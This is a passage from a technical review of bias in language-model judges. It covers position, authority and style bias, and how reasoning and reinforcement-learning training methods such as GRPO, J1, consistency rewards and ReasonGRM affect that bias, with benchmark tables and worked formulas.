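None of the remedies did much to reduce position bias, and the worked examples made it worse in R1. With the examples, R1's accuracy on Truthy-DPO fell from 74% to 62% when the better answer came first, but stayed at 78% when it came second. This may be because the published example addresses a different problem. It explains why the judge should ignore a prompt telling it to pay special attention to the first option, but real position bias involves no such instruction.

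The remedy worked most clearly against distraction. Without worked examples, Llama scored 45% on Truthy-DPO when the irrelevant sentence was about the better answer and 73% when it was about the worse one. With them, it scored 59% and 58%. The gap shrank from 28 points to 1, which is much better evidence of reduced bias than a rise in average accuracy would be.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that self-reflection works particularly well for reasoning models, but their results don't really support this. Under the authority cue in chemistry, self-reflection added 9 points for R1 and 22 for the distilled model, but 28 for Llama. Under the bandwagon cue in chemistry, it added 11 points for R1 and 13 for V3.

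### Why judges resist cues better on some questions

A simple model accounts for much of this. Let m be the judge's preference for the right answer with no cue, in log-odds, and let b be the cue's pull towards the wrong answer. With the cue, the preference becomes:

m′ = m − b

The verdict changes only if b is larger than m. If b is 1, a judge that gives the right answer a probability of 62% (m = 0.5) drops to 38% and changes its verdict. A judge that gives it 95% (m = 3) drops to 88% and doesn't. The cue's effect, b, is the same for both judges, but only the first would look biased in an experiment that counts changed verdicts.

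Reasoning can therefore make a judge more robust by increasing m, even if it doesn't change b. In maths, for example, R1 can solve the problem and reach a firm answer that a fake expert is then unlikely to change. V3 got only 60% of these questions right before the cue, so its confidence in many of its answers was presumably much lower.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, provide some support for the idea that cues mostly change close decisions. They tested eight models that write no text and return a probability for each answer, which shows how strongly the model prefers it. In most of their tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. The two exceptions were rewriting an answer in an emotional tone and adding a fake citation to the better answer, both of which changed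 even confident verdicts.

This also suggests that Wang and colleagues' distinction between factual questions and matters of preference is slightly off. R1's advantage over V3 under the authority cue came entirely from maths and chemistry, although history and psychology questions also have right answers. A model can't derive the date of a treaty by thinking for longer, so if it doesn't know the date, reasoning won't help it reject an expert's claim.

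Preference questions are even harder, because there may be no decisive fact. The reasoning can produce good points for both answers and leave m close to zero. Wang and colleagues describe traces in which reasoning models first assess the answers independently, then encounter the supposed consensus and gradually change their criteria until their verdicts match it. The rival hypothesis, that reasoning mostly justifies an existing preference, fits these cases fairly well.

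Still, m can't fully explain the results. R1 and V3 had similar accuracy on the preference datasets before the bandwagon cue, but R1 lost less accuracy after it. Either R1's correct verdicts were firmer or the cue pulled on them less. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Proofs and flawed experiments

If this account is right, a reasoning model should become biased again when the problems are too hard for it to check. Results from two 2026 benchmarks fit that prediction, although neither benchmark compares the same model with thinking on and off.

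In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect proof in each of 250 pairs. The proofs are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. The incorrect proofs include some with a single small change, some with misleading comments and some that are long and sophisticated.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct proof first | Accuracy, correct proof second | Same proof chosen in both orders |
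|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 47.0% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 14.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate judge, but it changed its choice on about a third of the pairs when the order of the two proofs changed. GPT-5.2 did so on nearly half. Some of these changes were due to chance, because Ulusan and colleagues ran the judges at a setting that makes their output quite random. But chance alone does not explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was 15 points more accurate when the correct proof came first.

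Selene-1-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, was more consistent than Claude Opus 4.5 both in the table above and on the paper's own consistency measure (73.5% against 70.4%), although the paper describes Claude Opus 4.5 as the most consistent judge. But Selene was right in both orders on only 44.4% of pairs, compared with 59.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was trained to write formal proofs, but as a judge it chose the first proof almost every time. Evidently a model can reason well in a subject and still be poor at judging others' reasoning in it. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such provers learn from correct proofs and get little practice at finding errors.

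The other benchmark concerns machine learning experiments. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers and used a language model to add one methodological flaw to each, typically changing about 2% of the text. The judges, which were frontier reasoning models, had to say which of the two versions was sounder.

They reported accuracy both for single presentations (p) and for pairs where the judge was right in both orders (q). A judge that is right in only one order gets half credit in p and none in q, so the share of pairs on which its choice depended on the order is:

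2(p − q)

For Claude Opus 4.6, p was about 66% and q was 43%, so the verdict depended on the order for roughly 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did much better, with p between 86% and 88% and q between 78% and 79%, but their verdicts still depended on the order for about one pair in six. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers removed pairs that were easy for several models, and human reviewers judged only an estimated 86% of the remaining pairs to be valid.

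The models made more wrong choices when the flawed design came first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design affects how the model judges the sound one. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models, especially the Claude Opus ones, wrote longer reasoning traces and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it was not simply guessing. It could spot the flaw, but whether it did, or gave the flaw enough weight, depended on which design it read first.

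### Newer judges with little or no thinking

On easier pairs, position bias has almost disappeared from some recent judges, and long reasoning does not seem to be the reason. Lukassen and colleagues ran the bias tests of Ye and colleagues on five language models from 2026 and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the 2026 judges, swapping the answers changed the verdict at most 6 percentage points more often than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 37 and 21 points in the older two. Three of the newer judges (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B) ran with thinking off, and the other two (GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) ran at low effort. All seven judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

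A short explanation may still have helped. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two of the models that write no text, were built from Qwen3.8-27B. The excess for a false majority was 6 points in Qwen3.8-27B but 26 and 27 points in the two models built from it. However, those two had also been trained further, and Lukassen and colleagues say they can't tell which change was responsible.

The newer judges were quite biased. All five changed too many verdicts when the researchers padded the better answer, because they marked padding down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. Fake citations and emotional language still counted against the better answer.

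In Wang and colleagues' study, attaching a fake authority to the worse answer raised judges' average accuracy on Emerton-DPO from 66% to 74%. They suggest that the citation prompted the judges to check the answers more carefully. A simpler explanation is that judges may distrust answers with dubious citations, which would make them look more accurate whenever the citation is on the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern among the models that write no text. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 41%.

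*Reliability without Validity* reports that reasoning models have less position bias, but this is not direct evidence that reasoning reduces the bias. The researchers turned off reasoning in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the judges comparable. The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-5.4 chose the first answer at a rate 8.3 percentage points from an even split, compared with 4.5 points for GPT-4o, which was released almost two years earlier.

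A model's position bias can also vary a lot between tasks, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will be unbiased on another. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and found 908 cases in which the order affected its choice. In 794 of them, it chose the second summary in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent cases on the same data.

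Two further comparisons from 2026 separate reasoning from other differences fairly well, but neither involves judging answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models' moral verdicts with thinking on and off. Thinking made verdicts less dependent on demographic details in three models and more dependent in none, which resembles what Jayarao and colleagues found with their diversity cue. The average amount of thinking per answer, though, ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

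*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning models on 30 tests of cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting number influences a judgment. None of the reasoning models was less biased than its counterpart. On average they were slightly more biased, by 0.031 on the paper's scale, but the 95% interval was −0.010 to +0.074, so the true difference could be zero.

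## How are judges trained to reason, and does training remove position bias?

Training a judge to reason usually makes its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, but it doesn't remove position bias. The largest judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained, with 70 billion parameters, still changed its choice on about one pair in five when the answers swapped places. Methods that target order effects directly improve consistency more than rewarding correct verdicts alone, but part of that gain comes from judges picking the wrong answer in both orders instead of only one.

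### Reinforcement learning step by step

Most developers train reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, which needs a correct verdict for each pair but no model explanation to copy. It works like this:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, for instance because only one of them solves the maths problem.
2. Show the judge a pair and sample several outputs, each a reasoning trace followed by a verdict.
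3. Give each output a reward, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Adjust the judge so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

For the last step, the judges in this section used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each output with the others that the judge wrote for the same prompt. If the G outputs earn rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of output i is:

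Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If the judge writes four traces about one pair and three reach the right verdict, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Trace | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the first three traces somewhat more likely and the fourth much less likely. If only one trace had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct trace on a hard pair.

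GRPO treats a whole output as a single action, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, explain, so every token in it gets the same advantage. The update then maximises this quantity, averaged over the tokens and outputs:

min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â) − β·D_KL

Here r is the token's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function limits the benefit of a single large change. With ε at 0.2, the value Xu and colleagues used, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The last term penalises the judge for drifting from a reference model, usually the model it started from.

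This procedure doesn't check the reasoning. If a judge picks the first answer and then writes a justification for it, it will be right about half the time, and when it is, GRPO reinforces that trace as strongly as a careful analysis.

With GRPO, a judge also learns nothing from the pairs on which its position bias is strongest. When all the traces for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and there is no learning signal. This happens if the judge always picks the first answer in a pair, because all four traces are then right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) tries to solve the problem of equal rewards by having a judge compare the traces themselves.

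### J1

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 judges from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 22,000 synthetic pairs. J1 is a good test case because they varied how training handled the order of responses while keeping the data the same.

About 17,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model produced the worse answer by writing a distorted version of the user's request and answering that. The other 5,000 prompts were maths problems, where the worse answer was a failed attempt. Making training data this way costs little and gives even open-ended requests a "correct" verdict. But noticing that an answer misses the request is a narrower skill than ranking two good answers.

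The basic reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues also put both orders of each pair into the same training batch, which let them try a consistency reward that was 1 only if the judge was right in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders and how often its choice changed with the order. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, mostly on maths, code and factual knowledge, and JudgeBench has 350.

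| Judge | PPE: right in both | PPE: choice changed | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained as a judge | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| J1 8B, each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| J1 8B, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
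| J1 70B, each pair in both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |

Ordinary training reduced position bias somewhat. On PPE Correctness, showing the judge both orders made almost no further difference, while the consistency reward cut the share of choices that changed with the order by another 8 points. The main J1 models were nevertheless trained on both orders with the basic reward, not the consistency reward.

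The consistency reward didn't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its accuracy on PPE Correctness, averaged over the two orders, was 58.3% with the reward and 58.8% without it. But the judge made fewer split decisions between the two orders, a drop of 8 percentage points. About 5 of those points became right in both orders, and most of the other 3 became wrong in both.

On JudgeBench, the consistency reward may have only reversed the judge's position bias. Without the reward, the judge scored 63.1% with the answers in their original order and 51.4% with them reversed. With the reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%, respectively.

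General reasoning training did not have the same effect as training to judge. DeepSeek's distilled versions of the two Llama models were right in both orders on 30.5% and 46.0% of JudgeBench pairs, slightly below the original Llama models (32.3% and 48.6%) and well below J1.

#### How much of this is noise?

In another J1 experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. This should change almost nothing under GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

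Yet the share of pairs on which the judge was right in both orders rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions. Differences of this size are probably due to chance, from training nearly the same judge twice and testing it on a small benchmark. The consistency reward's 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench is probably due to chance too. Its gain on PPE Correctness is more credible, since that benchmark is far larger and the negative reward changed accuracy there by only 0.1 points.

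Two other changes had small effects. Rewarding the correct output format lowered the JudgeBench score by 1.7 points, and prompting the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out raised the score by 2.3.

#### Pairwise and pointwise versions

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the two answers can tie. The judge earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

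On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. The best 8B pairwise judge was right in both orders on only 43.9% of pairs, so Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging is better by this stricter measure.

That comparison is a bit unfair to the pairwise judge, which gets no credit for a pair it judged correctly in only one order. If ties and changed choices both earn half credit, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. But the pointwise judge gave the worse answer a higher score on 36.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge chose the worse answer in both orders on about 27%. Swapping the order also exposes uncertainty in a pairwise judge's choices, whereas a pointwise judge's scores reveal uncertainty only when they tie.

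Relying on one rationale also hurts pointwise scores more than pairwise judgments. On PPE Preference, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers, the 70B pointwise judge got 50.6% right from a single output, against 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging the pointwise judge's scores over 32 outputs raised its accuracy to 65.1%.

### Four similar designs

Several other teams published reasoning judges within weeks of J1. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning alone. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) often began with distillation, in which the judge learns to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a family of judges of the same name.

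| Judge | Starting model | Distillation | Reward | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 Instruct | None | +2 for the right ranking, −1.5 for the wrong one, plus smaller terms for format and for matching reference scores | Free-form evaluation, then two scores |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 Instruct, or Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Traces from models such as o3 for the first, inherited from R1 for the second | +1 right, −1 wrong | Criteria for chat or its own solution for reasoning tasks, then a choice |
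| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | Imitates sampled critiques that reached the right verdict | +1 right, −1 wrong | Principles, a critique and a score for each answer |
| Reward Reasoning Models | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Inherited from R1 | +1 right, −1 wrong | Long free-form reasoning, then a choice |

Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives each answer its own score. But its prompt normally contains all the answers, so it can still have position bias. They shuffle the answers before sampling several judgments, partly for this reason.

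The distillation step can teach a judge to rationalise. For RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues asked the stronger model to justify why the labelled answer was better, so it knew the verdict before it wrote the reasoning. Liu and colleagues similarly put the right answer in the prompt for some of their examples, and noticed that the critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning afterwards should help, because the judge then has to reach the verdict without being told it, but the reward still depends only on whether the verdict is right.

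### Which training methods reduce position bias?

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They started with CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and trained it in several ways on about 10,000 pairs of answers to maths and logical reading questions. These are the results on JudgeBench:

| Training | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% |
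| Imitating a larger model's judgments | 62.9% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| GRPO, each pair in one order | 73.4% | 52.0% | 21.4% |
| GRPO, each pair in both orders, twice the training time | 77.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% |
| GRPO with advantages shared across orders | 81.1% | 56.9% | 24.3% |

Training the judge to imitate written reasoning from a model ten times its size made it less consistent. GRPO improved consistency. Showing the judge each pair in both orders during GRPO, rather than in one, raised consistency by about 4 points, but the share of pairs it got right in both orders fell slightly, so the added consistency came from pairs it got wrong in both orders.

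The last row shows the method Xu and colleagues propose. It samples 16 outputs for each order and adds together two advantages for each output. The first compares the output with the other 15 from the same order, and the second compares it with all 32 from both orders.

This fixes the problem described earlier. If the judge always picks the first answer, the advantages within each order are still zero. But across both orders half the outputs are right, so the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5. Picking the first answer then earns an advantage of +1 when that answer is better and −1 when it is worse, which gives training a signal for changing the judge's behavior.

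However, using the comparison across orders without the one within each order raised consistency only slightly, to 69.4%. The full method lowered the judge's accuracy on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety judgments, from 83.3% to 77.8%, presumably because all the judge's new training was on reasoning questions.

#### A lean that changes sides

Chen, Hu and colleagues report that consistency improved overall after training, but the overall figures do not show that the direction of the position bias also shifted. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B made the same choice in both orders on 77.1% of pairs. After training, JudgeLRM-7B did so on 84.5%, close to the 85.8% reported for GPT-4.

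Training reduced order-dependent verdicts, but nearly all of the reduction was in verdicts favouring the first answer, which fell from 13.0% to 5.4% of pairs. Those favouring the second went from 9.9% to 10.1%. As a result, the untrained model favoured the first answer by a net 3.0 points, while JudgeLRM favours the second by 4.7. If one system's answers always came second in an evaluation, JudgeLRM would give that system a larger unfair advantage than the untrained model would have given a system whose answers always came first.

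#### An average of 50%

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a pairwise judge for creative writing, which has no correct answers to check against. The researchers first collected example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on those and then applied GRPO.

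During GRPO, the judge's average preference for the first answer converged to about 50%, the correct figure for balanced data, but it kept varying from batch to batch. To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues gave correct verdicts less weight when they favored the position the judge had chosen more often in the current batch, and more weight when they favored the other. If the judge picked the first answer in 60 out of 100 cases, a correct verdict for the first answer counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much.

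Some of the variation may be harmless. Unless every batch has equal numbers of better answers in each slot, even a perfect judge will choose the first answer more often in some batches than in others. More seriously, a judge can choose the first answer 50% of the time on average and still have a lot of position bias. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs in both orders. On three pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, on three it picks whichever comes second, and on four it picks the same answer in both orders. It has chosen each slot exactly half the time, but its position consistency is only 0.4.

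Jia and colleagues also drop pairs that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong in a given order, since they provide no learning signal. This makes training more efficient, but it can exclude the very pairs on which the judge always picks the response in the same position.

#### Rewarding agreement with itself

A different kind of consistency can help too. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained judges without using human labels as the reward. The judge writes eight outputs about a pair, and its majority verdict, combined with its verdicts from earlier rounds of training, serves as the correct answer. Critiques that agree with this verdict and closely resemble the others earn a small bonus. (Human labels still played a minor role, because the researchers used them to remove pairs that the model already got right every time.)

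Qwen3-4B averaged 59.9% on RewardBench and JudgeBench before training, where a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Ordinary GRPO with human labels raised the average by 1.4 points, and the consistency-aware method raised it by 5.3.

These are gains in both accuracy and consistency, but we can roughly separate the two by applying the 2(p − q) formula from the previous section to the RewardBench results.

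| Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | Right in one order | Right in both | Estimated order-dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 18% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12% |

Ordinary training made the judge slightly more accurate but barely reduced its position bias. ConsistRM reached about the same accuracy and made the judge noticeably less sensitive to the order of the answers.

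This is slightly surprising because none of ConsistRM's rewards compares the two orders. Rewarding agreement probably makes close decisions firmer, so a slight preference for one position changes fewer of them. But if a judge usually picks the first answer in a pair, that choice becomes the "correct" verdict, and training will reward the bias.

### What can a consistency reward teach?

The consistency reward in J1 acts on order directly. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge is right when the better answer comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Let m be the average of the two and d half the gap between them. If the judge writes its traces for the two orders independently, the expected rewards are:

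- Correctness reward = (p₁ + p₂)/2 = m
- Consistency reward = p₁ × p₂ = m² − d²

A judge that is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other has the same average accuracy as a judge that is right 70% of the time in both, so each gets a correctness reward of 0.7. The consistency reward is 0.45 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so it favours the judge without position bias.

Things look worse on pairs that are too hard for the judge. Suppose it can't tell which answer is better, and the longer answer is better in half of these pairs. It could follow any of three strategies:

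| Strategy | Correctness reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pick at random | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correctness reward is the same for all three. The consistency reward is highest for picking the longer answer, because length doesn't change when the answers swap places. So a consistency reward could in principle replace position bias with length bias, or with a preference for any other feature that doesn't depend on the order. The J1 judge was wrong in both orders more often with the consistency reward, as we would expect if this happened. But we would see the same pattern if the judge had only become firmer about close decisions.

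Penalising length bias in the same way would require two versions of each pair that differ only in length, and a reward for judging both correctly. Xu and colleagues present their method as suitable for any change to a prompt that leaves the task the same, so it could extend to length. But the second version would be much harder to make than it is for position bias, because swapping two answers doesn't affect their quality, while lengthening an answer or changing its style can easily make it better or worse.

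Pointwise scoring removes order effects without any special reward, but a pointwise judge can still give a higher score to a longer or better-formatted answer.

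## Do trained reasoning judges resist length, style and other surface features?

Judges trained to reason are much better than most conventional reward models at rejecting a wrong answer that is long or well formatted. But the most direct comparison, which ran one judge with and without reasoning, found almost no style bias in either case. Reasoning made that judge more accurate, mainly in maths and code. For other surface features, training data seems to matter more than reasoning.

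### RM-Bench

Researchers can stress-test a judge by adding surface features it might favor to the wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with length and formatting. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement". A reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

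The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. In chat, the researchers made it insert factual errors into correct answers, and in maths and code they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in plainer styles, which gave a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version in markdown. Each correct version meets each wrong version, so every prompt produces nine comparisons:

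| Correct answer | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct answer in the easy split and the wrong answer in the hard split. In the normal split, both answers have the same style. The stylistic contrast is much larger for chat, where correct answers average 40 tokens when concise and 423 in markdown, than for code, where they average 503 and 664.

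### The gap between easy and hard

The drop in accuracy from easy to hard is a simple measure of style bias. Most of the scores below come from *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), and those for GRM-gemma2-2B come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). "Scalar" means a conventional reward model.

| Judge | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
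|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Scalar | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 83.4% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 24.7 |
| JudgeLRM | Reasoning | 73.2% | 66.2% | 54.8% | 18.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 Instruct | Reasoning | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 15.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, from distilled Qwen | Reasoning | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 12.8 |
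| ReasonGRM 32B | Reasoning | 90.1% | 88.5% | 81.8% | 8.3 |

(Chen, Gao and colleagues print 76.2% for JudgeLRM's normal score, but this looks like a misprint. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, give 66.2%, which fits JudgeLRM's overall average of 64.7%.)

Both scalar models scored below chance on the hard split, while the best reasoning judges scored above 75%. Small differences between papers mean little, since Shinoda and colleagues measured the same INF model at 52.4% on that split, almost 8 points higher than in the table.

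The gap also depends on how good the judge is at the task. In the earlier model of how cues change verdicts, m was the judge's log-odds preference for the right answer and b was how far the cue shifted it. Here the easy score reflects m + b and the hard score m − b. If b is 1, a judge with m = 1 scores 88% on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones, a gap of 38 points. A judge with m = 3 scores 98% and 88%, a gap of only 10 points, even though style shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

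Half the difference between the easy and hard scores in log-odds gives a rough estimate of b: about 1.0 for GRM-gemma2-2B, 0.5 for the distilled RM-R1 and 0.4 for JudgeLRM. So RM-R1's greater accuracy doesn't fully explain its smaller gap, and JudgeLRM probably looks more biased than RM-R1 in the table only because it is less accurate. This estimate treats all pairs as equally difficult, which they aren't.

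These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training data and format. Size is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the 70B scalar model has the largest gap. The two RM-R1 models are more closely matched, with 32 billion parameters each and similar reinforcement learning. The one that started from a distilled reasoning model has a slightly smaller gap, but its advantage is mostly in maths (91.8% against 80.2%) and code (74.1% against 66.8%). In chat it scored 74.2%, about a point lower than the other. It had also learned from about 800,000 distillation examples, according to Chen, Li and colleagues, while the other had learned from 8,700.

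### ReasonGRM

ReasonGRM has the best hard score in the table. Chen, Gao and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, and trained it in three stages:

1. They applied GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts.
2. They had the resulting model write several reasoning traces for each pair, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and fine-tuned the original QwQ on the best remaining trace.
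3. They applied GRPO again, using only pairs that the model still sometimes got wrong.

To choose the best trace in the second stage, they multiplied the average probability that the model had given to each token of the reasoning by the same average for the answer:

R* = mean(p of reasoning tokens) × mean(p of answer tokens)

R* is presented as a measure of consistent and valid reasoning, but a high R* only means that the model gave its own text a high probability, which could also be true of a glib justification. On RewardBench, three smaller models trained on traces chosen by R* scored only 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the same models trained on randomly chosen correct traces.

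In the paper's case study, a judge notices an error and still chooses the answer that contains it. A user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. The better answer is one sentence, while the worse one is a long markdown breakdown that says the education takes two to three years and then mentions a requirement equivalent to about five. The original QwQ went back and forth, noted both figures, and chose the long answer because it was more comprehensive. ReasonGRM chose the short answer because the long one was inconsistent.

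That is only one example, and the paper gives no RM-Bench score for the original QwQ, so it's unclear how much of ReasonGRM's resistance to style came from the three stages. On RewardBench, the three stages raised QwQ's overall score from 90.4% to 92.3%. Its Chat Hard score rose from 80.5% to 86.5% after the first stage, then fell to 83.6% by the end.

### One judge with and without reasoning

Wu and colleagues provide the best matched comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge in two modes that use the same weights. In the fast mode, it reads both answers and immediately outputs A or B. In the slow mode, the word "tie" at the end of the prompt makes it reason before its verdict. The 20,000 training pairs came from the collection Chen, Li and colleagues assembled for RM-R1.

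| RM-Bench | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79.4% | 89.5% | +10.1 |
| Normal | 80.1% | 87.8% | +7.7 |
| Hard | 81.5% | 87.4% | +5.9 |
| Chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 |
| Safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 |
| Maths | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 |
| Code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 |

Reasoning helped least on the hard split, where it should have helped most if it reduced style bias. Without reasoning, the judge was 2 points more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, but with reasoning it was 2 points less accurate on the hard pairs. A 4B version showed the same pattern. The gains in maths and code fit the earlier results from switching thinking on and off in small Qwen 3 models.

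On RM-Bench, reasoning corrected 952 of the fast mode's mistakes but introduced 331 new ones, about one for every three corrections. Wu and colleagues attribute the new mistakes to overthinking and sensitivity to superficial reasoning.

The fast mode's average on RM-Bench was about 80% both before and after the slow mode was trained, so that training probably didn't make the fast mode less biased, even though the two modes share weights.

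The training pairs alone don't explain why the fast mode had no style gap when scalar models have such large ones. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a scalar version of Gemma 2 9B on Skywork preference data, which also supplied almost three-quarters of Wu and colleagues' pairs. That model still scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 42.4% on hard ones.

Seeing both answers together may make it easier to spot the one word that differs. But GPT-4o also saw both answers and still had a gap of 25 points, so the format can't be enough by itself. Another possibility is that Qwen3's original training as a reasoning model made it a better judge even when it writes no reasoning. The comparison shows that this judge didn't need to reason before its verdict to resist style, but it can't rule out a benefit from earlier training in reasoning.

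### Reducing the gap without reasoning

Several methods shrink the gap between easy and hard scores in scalar models. Shinoda and colleagues tested an existing correction that estimates how much of a model's score depends on length and subtracts it. With this correction, GRM-gemma2-2B's easy score fell from 86.7% to 69.5% and its hard score rose from 45.7% to 67.0%, which cut the gap from 41 points to less than 3. But the model was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when their styles matched, as its normal score went from 71.5% to 70.2%.

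The same correction went too far in another model, FsfairX, which switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones and scored 59.6% on easy pairs and 80.1% on hard ones. A high score on hard pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased unless its score on easy pairs is also high.

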